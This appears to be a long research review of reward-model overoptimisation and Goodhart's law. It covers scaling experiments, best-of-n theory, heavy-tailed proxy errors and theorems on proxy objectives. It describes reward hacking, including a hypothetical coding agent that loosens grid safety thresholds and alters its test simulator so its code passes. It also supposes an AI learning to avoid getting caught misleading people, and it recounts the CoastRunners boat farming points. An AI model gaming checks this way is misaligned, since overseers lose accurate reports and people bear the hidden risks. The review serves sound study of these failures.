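Gao and colleagues compared the optimisation of models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with better answers and had less to gain, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is mild evidence against the idea that a more capable model automatically pushes a proxy to greater extremes. However, they tested only two sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate its judge. They warn that their formulas may fail for models that can.

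A KL penalty acted like early stopping. Training settled sooner, but penalised and unpenalised models had about the same gold score at any given KL divergence. The penalised models had higher proxy scores at the same divergence, so the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Collecting fresh labels during optimisation might help more. Suppose developers stop k times to collect new comparisons and train a new reward model each time. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the reinforcement learning formula gains an extra term, βd log k. The peak then occurs at k times the distance and is k times as high. The peak can't keep rising with k for ever, and Gao and colleagues expect this relationship to fail once the stages become short enough.

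### The proxy score, and a riddle about a sponge

The proxy score kept rising over the whole measured range. It eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, but the researchers never found a formula that fitted it well, and the ones they tried underestimated it at high KL divergence. The rise is partly arithmetic for best-of-n, since the highest of 1,000 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 100, but nothing guarantees that the score will rise in reinforcement learning.

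These smooth curves are averages over many questions. One was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a remark about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole.

The gold model scored the pothole answer 0.55 and the sponge answer 0.48, although the sponge is the correct answer to the riddle. The gold model is therefore also a proxy. The experiment measures how far two reward models' scores diverge as one of them is optimised against. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure any further gap between the gold model's scores and what people want.

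### Other ways of training, other judges

Developers soon adopted methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimisation still occurs with these methods. They trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, and asked GPT-4 whether each summary was better than a human-written one.

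Win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Models with a loose limit on KL divergence did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data. The smallest models deteriorated soonest, while the largest hardly deteriorated under one of the three methods. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, but so did a quadratic in d, so the data are stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for the formula.

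Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested language models as judges of creative writing, with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge trained on Reddit votes. Some of the smaller judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing the better of two stories, and others gave only a verdict. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the models trained with verdict-only judges became better writers.

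The clearest decline was in a writer trained by a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters. The writer reached a gold rating of 803 on an Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into points, and then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 300 points means that the higher-rated side wins about 85 per cent of the time. By then, a writer whose judge was the same model with no training as a judge had a rating of 542.

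The two kinds of judge also differed in their training, so reasoning itself may not be the problem. The gold judge agreed with Reddit votes on only 79 per cent of story pairs, and a limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Still, the result is a reason for caution when choosing a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed test, because that accuracy doesn't show how far a model can safely optimise against the reward model.

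### Four possible shapes

True reward often rises and then falls as optimisation increases, but the fall is not inevitable. Under best-of-n, a distortion in the reward model does no harm if it leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, as with the uniform overrating that Wahi describes.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tried to work out which shapes are possible. They replace each proxy score with its percentile, u, among the starting model's answers. Let r(u) be the average true reward of answers at percentile u. The best of n answers has percentile u with density n·u^(n−1), so its expected true reward is:

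f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

Their theorem states that f either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. It has three conditions:

- Stronger optimisation must consistently shift probability towards higher percentiles, so that the ratio of the new density to the old one rises with u.
- The rate at which the logarithm of the density changes, as optimisation gets stronger, must also rise with u.
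- True reward must be bounded.

Best-of-n meets the conditions on the density. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four shapes of the true reward curve by how true reward changes with the proxy score at each end of the scale.

| Shape of the curve | True reward near the lowest proxy scores | True reward near the highest proxy scores |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Rising | Rising |
| Reward hacking (up, then down) | Rising | Falling |
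| "Reward grokking" (down, then up) | Falling | Rising |
| Immediate decline | Falling | Falling |

The theorem is too strong as stated, because a curve can turn more than once even when all three conditions hold. In the table below, reward A is r(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰, which closely tracks the proxy for about 95 per cent of answers and then falls sharply to 0 at the top. Reward B is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles and for the top 1 per cent, and 0 for all others. Reward B could arise if a judge overrated one flashy kind of bad answer but still ranked the best answers first.

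| n | Expected true reward, A | Expected true reward, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 25 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

Reward A produces the familiar rise and fall, while Reward B rises, falls and rises again. The proof is wrong because it applies a standard result about sign changes to a function that changes with n, but the result requires a fixed function.

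An extra condition repairs the theorem for best-of-n. If r is smooth, the slope of f can be written as:

f′(n) = ∫₀¹ r′(u) · uⁿ · (−log u) du

This is a weighted sum of the slopes of r, and a larger n moves the weight towards higher percentiles. So if r changes direction at most once, so does f. The four shapes are then the only possible ones, although a peak may fall below n = 1, and then even the second sample lowers true reward. If r can change direction more than once, a fall in true reward doesn't prove that it will keep falling.

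*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) derives the same four shapes in a different way, for problems with checkable answers. A second sample helps if a correct answer has a better than even chance of outscoring a wrong one. With many samples, success depends on whether correct or wrong answers have the more extreme high scores. This classification avoids the difficulty with the theorem because it describes only the start and end of the curve.

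If both groups' scores follow normal distributions, accuracy rises and then falls when correct answers have the higher average but wrong answers are more spread out. Yano and colleagues estimate the n at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one:

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

Here μ is a group's average score, σ is its standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones and have a standard deviation of 1. The crossover then comes at about 7 samples if the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5, about 3,000 if it is 1.25, and about 270,000 if it is 1.2. A small difference in spread can therefore determine whether anyone observes the fall.

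### Stopping at the peak

Khalaf and colleagues propose finding the peak and stopping there. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and finds the n at which the slope of f is zero. For reward A, this gives n = 10. At n = 100, expected true reward is no higher than for a single random answer.

They also recommend soft selection, which draws n answers and picks one at random, favouring higher scores. In one test they took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy agree with true reward except in the top 5 per cent, where they reversed the order. From about 50 samples upwards, well-tuned soft selection gave about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small proxies on labels from a gold model, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. The method found the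 peak in true reward when there was one, but when the proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best setting was no optimisation.

HedgeTune's main weakness is that it needs true scores for calibration. This is practical when a slow, costly judge can score a sample of answers, but not when nobody can recognise a good answer. The algorithm also assumes there is only one turning point. With reward B, the slope is zero near n = 3 and again near n = 25, and both are much worse than n = 1,000.

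### How far preference data can take a model

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that a fraction p of all answers suits any given question. In their model, developers have M comparisons between pairs of answers and a KL budget of K nats.

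The best of m random draws from a normal distribution is, for large m, about σ√(2 log m) above average. A budget of K nats allows a model to choose the best of roughly e^K answers. But M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the question, and the data contain no information about the rest. Aouad and colleagues prove that no method can gain more than:

σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

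They also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a gain of the same order. So the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. While K is smaller than log M, the gain is proportional to √K, which is Gao's d. This matches the early rise in Gao's curves.

Extra data raises the limit very slowly. If every answer suits the question (p = 1), the limit is about 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000. Doubling the 300,000 comparisons would raise the limit by less than 3 per cent.

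Raising the budget K above roughly log(pM) brings no further gain, so Aouad and colleagues advise setting it close to that value. Developers usually won't know p, but they can still use the rule to adjust a budget that already works. With ten times as many comparisons, they can raise the budget by about 2.3 nats, which for best-of-n means drawing about ten times as many samples.

The theory predicts that true reward levels off, whereas in Gao's curves it falls. The theory's ideal proxy is the best possible estimate of true reward from the data, and optimising harder against it eventually stops raising true reward but does not lower it. A reward model trained in practice is not ideal, so exceeding the budget can make the answers worse.

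To test the dependence on M, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward. For the smallest proxy, they compared four formulas by how much of the variation each explained.

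| Peak gain grows in line with | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They hardly distinguish √log M from log M. When the researchers added noise to the smallest proxy's labels, log M fitted slightly better. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, √log M fitted slightly better, and the difference was statistically significant. The experiment added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so extra comparisons on old prompts might help less. The researchers also used gold scores to find each peak, so they tested how high the peak was but not whether their rule for K would find it.

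### The lawyer that didn't answer

A proxy can do damage without being a learned model. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words, and did not depend on whether the answer was correct. They then tested the model on 320 questions from 16 kinds of legal task.

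| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Answers in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy when it gave an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| "Lawyerly" score, from 0 to 1 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Accuracy fell by 0.43, mostly because the model stopped giving answers. The instructions asked it to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and each response was limited to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). By the end of training, responses reached this limit, often leaving no room for the answer line. The model may also have learned to avoid committing to an answer, but this experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would help distinguish them.

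The near-perfect lawyerly score mainly tracks length, so it is less impressive than it looks. Citations rose tenfold but still averaged less than one per response. Accuracy when the model did answer was measured on only about 35 responses, too few to show that its legal reasoning had not deteriorated. Sahoo and Shenk also tested only one model in one training run.

The legal case also shows that capping a reward gives no protection if the model can't reach the cap. The reward for length stopped growing at about 308 words, but responses hit the token limit before reaching that length. The shape of the true reward curve also depends on how one scores missing answers. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0, true reward fell only from an already low 0.10 to about 0.03, whereas plain accuracy collapsed.

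### Which curves level off

The best gain available from a fixed set of comparisons plateaus as the KL budget grows. True reward falls under continued optimisation against a fixed, flawed reward model, at least in most of these experiments. The proxy score rose throughout Gao's experiment, but that doesn't prove it has no ceiling. The legal proxy, for example, was capped at 6 points by construction, and its average was still below 2 when training ended.

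A model trained by reinforcement learning may have learned to pursue high scores, or only to write long answers that happened to earn them. Its score could follow the same curve in either case, so these curves don't show which it learned. To find out, researchers would have to change what earns the reward, or offer the model more of it, and see what the model does.

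## When errors in the proxy outgrow its value

True reward often eventually starts to fall as a proxy is optimised, but some proxies withstand optimisation far better than others. Several groups have tried to prove why. The simplest approach is to model a proxy score as the true value plus an error, then work out whether high value or large error produces the highest scores.

### Normal and heavy-tailed errors

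Suppose an answer's score is its value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Answers that score 6 then have an average value of 3. An answer could reach 6 with a value of 6 and no error, but a value of 3 and an error of 3 is about 8,000 times as likely, because extreme values are so rare in a normal distribution. If the error's variance were 4, the average value would be a fifth of the score, or 1.2. In both cases, a higher score means a better answer on average, so more optimisation helps.

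A heavy-tailed error changes this because its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so one enormous error is more likely than a moderately large error combined with a moderately large value. The table compares the normal error with a heavy-tailed one of the same variance (a rescaled Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom).

| Score | Expected value, normal error | Expected value, heavy-tailed error |
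|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

With the heavy-tailed error, expected value peaks at a score of about 3, which roughly one answer in 60 exceeds. Above that, error makes up a growing share of the score, and expected value falls back toward the average of 0. Below the peak, the heavy-tailed proxy is as good as the other proxy or slightly better, so a test on ordinary answers wouldn't reveal the problem.

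What matters is which tail is heavier. If value is heavy-tailed and the error isn't, the highest scores mostly reflect real value.

### Why a KL penalty may not help

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results. If value and error are independent and light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, then expected value rises without limit as optimisation increases. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, expected value returns to that of the original model, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart.

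A KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, may not prevent errors in the proxy from outgrowing its value, because a policy can gain an enormous proxy score while hardly moving. For example, a policy could give answers with errors above some threshold t a total probability of 10/t, and otherwise behave as before. This would raise the average score by about 10 or more, whatever the threshold. The KL divergence would depend on how rare such errors were originally.

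| Threshold t | Share of extreme answers | KL if errors exceed t with probability 1/t³ | KL if errors exceed t with probability e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy can make the KL divergence arbitrarily small by producing rarer and more extreme errors. Almost all its answers are the ones it would have given anyway, so their average value hardly changes. With the exponential tail, the same gain always requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

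This proves that such policies exist but leaves open whether training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty, the score and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, which might allow value to grow too. They are more worried about developers who hold KL at a fixed target. Once the score is high, a model under that constraint can raise it more by making its rare errors more extreme than by improving its usual answers.

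Capping each answer's score rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but capping only the average score does not. A policy near the cap on its average can gain only by reducing its KL divergence, and it can do this without losing score by exploiting rare, enormous errors in the proxy. Capping individual scores can do damage when the true value is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

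### Errors that depend on value

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 answers from a chat model scores that looked roughly normally distributed. The researchers then searched for strings of text that it overrated. A policy that used the best of these strings 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average score, so the exploit offered little benefit. A more powerful search might find worse exploits, and a 2024 test of two models is weak evidence about today's models.

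The result implies that true reward shouldn't fall if errors are light-tailed and independent of value, yet it fell in Gao's experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments weren't independent.

An example from Kwa and colleagues shows how little the error needs to depend on value for optimisation to stop raising value. Value is normal with variance 1. The proxy equals the true value except for answers with values between −1 and 1, where it adds a normal error with variance 4. The proxy is unbiased at every level of value, and its errors are light-tailed. But a score of 10 almost certainly belongs to a mediocre answer with a large error, because answers worth 10 are much rarer. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of expected value as 0. The limit is 1, because the mediocre answers that get very high scores are mostly those with values near 1, but value stops rising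 in either case.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had distinguished a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which excessive optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They assumed that error and value were independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption and defined four outcomes:

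| Outcome | Correlation of proxy and value among high scorers | Expected value as optimisation increases |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not specified | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | Not specified | Falls to its minimum |

Kwa's "catastrophic" case counts only as weak under these definitions, because value returns to its average rather than falling to its minimum. The benign case is the first example in this section, with two normal distributions. The overall correlation between score and value in that example is 0.71, but it is only about 0.2 among answers scoring above 6. These answers have nearly the same score, so the small differences in score between them are a poor guide to value. A developer who tracked only the correlation would take this drop as a warning,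 even though the case is benign.

For the normal case, let a be the variance of value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. Among answers scoring above a high threshold m, Majka and El-Mhamdi find an expected value of about:

m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this is half the threshold. The relationship is linear when value and error are jointly normal, so a proxy that starts out positively correlated with value never becomes harmful. For value to rise and then fall, there must be a heavy tail or a less regular kind of dependence between value and error.

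Their example of the strong form has both. Value is never negative and averages 1, and less valuable answers tend to have larger errors. If errors exceed x with probability 1/x², answers with errors above 10 have an expected value of 0.01. If the probability is 1/x³, which gives a lighter tail, their expected value is only 0.001, because rarer errors tend to occur in even less valuable answers. Nearly all extremely high scores come from large errors, so expected value eventually falls towards zero. It falls faster with the lighter tail, so lighter tails are not always safer.

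### What the proxy leaves out

Competition for resources is one reason errors might depend on value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes that people care about, each with a lowest possible level. Limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. People give a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot maximises it.

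If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy must be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on something the proxy measures, and score higher.

In one of their examples, the designers of a content recommendation system care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four values can't add up to more than 100, and the proxy counts only revenue and quality. The table adds an illustrative starting point and assumes that no attribute can fall below zero, that the system uses spare resources first, and that it treats the two counted attributes equally and the two omitted ones equally.

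| Stage | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Spare resources used | 3.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best for people | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Later | 6.5 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| Best for the proxy | 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy measures revenue and quality perfectly, but true value still rises and then falls.

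Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the harm has no limit. One is that some attribute omitted from the proxy can fall far enough. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth argues that these conditions are both too weak and too strong. They are too weak because they can hold even when a floor limits the damage. Suppose happiness x and beauty y matter equally, neither can fall below zero, and 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. A robot that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 of it and no beauty. That is worse than starting with 3 of each, but slightly better than starting with 2 of each. The conditions are too strong because they exclude every measure of value that has a lower limit, though proxies can clearly fail even when there is one.

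Neth suggests a more modest condition. If an attribute omitted from the proxy is above its minimum today, and every possible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's, then maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. The recommender meets this condition because the best possible total without any diversity is 17.3, below the starting total of 18.

The result depends on several assumptions:

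- People always prefer more of each attribute, other things equal.
- Lowering any attribute always frees resources for the others.
- The proxy stays fixed, and the robot can change everything that matters.
- The robot goes on until it reaches the proxy's maximum, or gets as close as it likes.

The second assumption often fails. A site whose users are miserable may lose advertising revenue, so a system optimising only for revenue would have an incentive to keep them reasonably content. This protects users' well-being only as far as revenue depends on it. Reviewers also questioned how far the results apply to current systems, according to NeurIPS's summary of the reviews, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020).

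Critics object to the fourth assumption because trained neural networks don't generally behave like such optimisers. Nobody specifies a network's individual parameters, yet most of them don't go to extreme values in training. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, was heavily optimised to predict text, but it shows no tendency to seek out text that is easy to predict. People's visual systems also learn to reduce prediction errors, yet people don't spend all day in dark rooms, where what they see would be easy to predict.

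The point about parameters is weak, since a network with moderate parameters can still behave in extreme ways. The other two points are better, and they match Turner's distinction between the signal that shapes an agent and the drive it acquires. They limit the theorem to processes that actually maximise the proxy. Best-of-n sampling and long training runs come close to this, but a trained model may not.

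### Walls and angles

Optimising a proxy can also lower true reward in small environments where no score can be extreme. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Each policy is a point in space, and the possible policies together form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction, and a policy's expected reward is how far it lies in that direction.

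Suppose the proxy points in the direction (1, 1) and the true reward in the direction (−0.5, 1), about 72 degrees apart. The policy starts at (0, 0), and the solid is a rectangle whose walls cap the first coordinate at 3 and the second at 1. At first the policy moves in the proxy's direction.

| Position | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1), where it meets a wall | 2 | 0.5 |
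| (3, 1), the corner | 4 | −0.5 |

At (1, 1) the policy can't go any higher. It can now gain proxy reward only by moving along the wall, and every step lowers true reward. The two reward functions haven't changed, but the wall blocks the movement that raised both rewards together.

This suggests a stopping rule for designers who don't know the true reward but can put an upper limit, θ, on its angle from the proxy. A step is certain to increase true reward only if its direction is within 90° − θ of the proxy's, so training should stop when the next step is outside that range. In the example, θ is 72°, so steps must be within 18° of the proxy's direction. The slide along the wall is 45° from it, so training stops at (1, 1), the best point on the path.

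The rule has to allow for the worst case, so it can stop too early. If the true reward had been in the direction (1, 0.5), sliding to the corner would have raised it from 1.5 to 3.5, and a designer using the same 72-degree limit would have missed this gain. Karwowski and colleagues prove that stopping early prevents any fall in true reward, and derive bounds on how much reward it can forgo.

They also measured how often true reward falls without the rule, and found that it did in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 combinations of small simulated worlds and reward functions. Most proxies in these worlds could therefore be fully optimised without a fall in true reward. The worlds were grids, trees and random networks, and the researchers made each proxy by mixing the true reward with another random reward. A different mixture would change the percentage, so it isn't an estimate of how often true reward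 falls with proxies that people design.

### How much a safe objective would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain for a very capable agent to pursue it safely. They consider objectives that depend only on outcomes, such as rewarding an agent for curing cancer by whatever method. Their result does not cover objectives that depend directly on actions, such as training a system to imitate people.

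An agent with a random policy is less dangerous than a capable agent with a random objective. The first knows nothing about the world or about what people want. A humanoid robot with an untrained controller, for example, will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. Random behaviour is safe because most ways of causing a disaster take skill. An agent with a random objective knows how the world works and uses that knowledge to pursue something arbitrary. If it is capable enough, it may rearrange the world into something that people can't live in.

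Marklund and colleagues count performance as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold, T, set somewhere between the results of these two kinds of ignorance. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1/p) × D(T, v)

Here v is slightly above the average value that comes from maximising a random objective. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability T and one that does so with probability v. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The quantity p is the best chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so they need to specify something like a list of about 1/p safe outcomes instead of just one.

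If T is 0.5, v is 0.001 and p is one in a billion, the formula gives about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot of human feedback, but not an impossible amount. If v were 2^(−1,000,000), the total would be about 60 terabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be prohibitive, because describing one complete outcome might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of entries. But the formula counts the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, and far fewer bits are needed if safe outcomes are fairly common.

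The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But real reward models generalise, so marking one blackout as bad presumably teaches them something about other blackouts. A second version of the theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the number of alternatives could still be huge, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. They leave other kinds of generalisation, which designers would rely on, to future work.

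In one of their examples, a power company rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The grid looks more reliable, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An agent that acted at random would struggle even to get a code change accepted.

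The theorem holds even though both the true reward and the proxy are limited. True reward lies between −1 and 1, and the proxy has a highest-ranked outcome. A ceiling therefore doesn't make an objective safe if the agent is capable enough to reach it in a way that nobody would want.

Limited capability can make even a poor proxy useful. Marklund and colleagues start with a random choice among policies that look equally good to someone who knows nothing, then tilt it slightly towards policies with higher proxy scores. They prove that, however few bits of information the designers can supply, some proxy with a small enough tilt does better than the untilted choice, provided the policies sometimes differ in true value. This result, which they call Goldilocks' law, matches the early rise in the reward-model experiments, but it gives no method for finding the right proxy or tilt and no estimate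 of the gain.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) refine the group's earlier idea of catastrophe. They measure an agent's damage on a scale that runs from the value of the world without the agent down to the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase moves the world slightly down this scale, while one that undoes most of what people have built moves it close to the bottom.

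### Limits are not forecasts

Many of these results describe what happens as optimisation continues without end, but not how soon trouble starts. Suppose a judge's errors are normal for all but one answer in a trillion, and heavy-tailed for that one. In the limit, expected value still returns to average. But a user who takes the best of a thousand answers has only about a one-in-a-billion chance of drawing such an answer. Reinforcement learning is more dangerous because it can make a rare answer common. Producing one of these answers every time would take about 28 nats of KL divergence.

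In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) apply the distinction to the most extreme claim of this kind. Under their weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", an agent that pursued almost any goal far enough would cause human extinction. They take no position on whether this is true, but point out that even if it is, it would not follow that AI will cause extinction. That would also depend on how much optimisation extinction requires and how much future systems will apply.

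They also ask what a mathematical model would need in order to test the usual argument for the hypothesis. They compare the problem to predicting whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model with a stationary Moon can't settle the matter, however careful its mathematics. For extinction, they think an informative model needs at least these features:

- Things people care about, such as being alive or happy, are made of simpler parts instead of being labels in the model.
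- The agent can alter or dismantle almost anything, including whatever keeps people alive.
- Some outcomes represent human extinction.
- The agent has at least one realistic way around restrictions, such as influencing other agents, copying itself, disabling safeguards or using dynamics that its designers didn't foresee.

The models in this section leave out most of this. Kwa's model represents value as a single number, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's treats diversity and well-being as primitive quantities, and Marklund's theorem attaches rewards directly to outcomes. They can show how a proxy fails, but they offer little evidence about whether the failure would kill everyone.

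A model with all these features might be too complicated for anyone to work out what an optimal agent would do in it. A direct experimental test of the hypothesis would need an agent powerful enough to be dangerous if the hypothesis were true. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that current scientific methods may be unable to detect the risk even if it is real.

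## What trained agents do when the proxy is plentiful

Most proofs about proxies assume an agent that keeps maximising, but a trained agent may not. Few researchers have directly tested whether a trained system stops pursuing its proxy when given more of it than it can use, though some experiments come close.

### What reward leaves behind

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* includes a test for whether an agent wants reward itself. The agent chooses between reward without the finished task and the finished task without reward. A "reward optimiser" reliably takes the reward.

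Turner expects most trained agents to choose the finished task, for the same reason that the cleaning robot may tidy without seeking button presses. People fit this expectation less well, since Turner grants that most of them, unless very hungry, would rather feel the pleasure of eating a pizza without having one than have the pizza without the pleasure.

Training selects for agents that score well, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies a high score. If the goal in every training level is the only red object, an agent that pursues red objects scores exactly as well as one that pursues reward, so training doesn't favour either one.

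Language models complicate the argument because their pretraining includes text about reward, so thoughts about reward are already present for reinforcement learning to strengthen. Turner noted in 2022 that pretraining would change the starting point in ways the essay did not analyse.

If Turner is right, an agent trained on a limited reward may still learn a drive that has no limit. For example, a robot might earn reward for only the first ten pieces of rubbish it bins each day. If it never finds more than ten in training, it may learn to bin any rubbish it finds, and it would have no reason to stop at ten in a dirtier building. An agent trained on an unlimited reward could also learn only a modest drive, if it never had the chance to collect much.

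### Motives that fit the reward too well

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes (2025) worries about agents whose motives match their reward too closely. Byrnes imagines a future AI that learns as a brain does, with one process updating its beliefs and another its desires. For example, learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes only a person's beliefs, while trying a new activity and enjoying it creates a desire to do it again.

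The longer both processes run, the more closely such an AI's desires match the reward function, including the function's mistakes. If the reward counts positive feedback from people, an AI that understands people well may come to want to force them to give that feedback.

This resembles overfitting in statistics, where a model first learns the real pattern and then starts fitting noise. The usual remedy is to stop training early. Byrnes doubts that this would work here, because an AI would probably learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people". The first rule is no more complicated than the second, and people get annoyed when they catch someone misleading them. An AI that stopped learning before it reached the second rule would keep the wrong desire.

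Byrnes is more interested in stopping some updates and allowing others. People learn compassion in the company of others, yet most don't unlearn it when nobody is around to be hurt. Byrnes attributes this to the brain updating certain social feelings only when it detects a person. An agent can also protect its own desires, as people do when they refuse to try cigarettes for fear of getting hooked.

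But freezing desires is dangerous too, because what the agent ends up wanting then depends on what it happened to learn first. The agent may also interpret a vague desire such as "human flourishing" strangely in situations unlike any it has seen. Byrnes offers no solution to this dilemma.

Turner and Byrnes disagree less than they seem to, because Byrnes is describing an agent that plans, which Turner's claim doesn't cover. Continued learning would also teach an agent to respect a limit that is in the reward, but it would gradually remove any moderation that the reward doesn't support.

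Byrnes uses the idea to separate two kinds of failure. In specification gaming, the agent's desires go wrong because it keeps updating them towards a faulty reward, while in goal misgeneralisation they go wrong because it hasn't updated them enough. The best-known example of specification gaming comes from a boat race.

### The boat that kept circling

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress round it. The researchers had assumed a high score would mean a good race.

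The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

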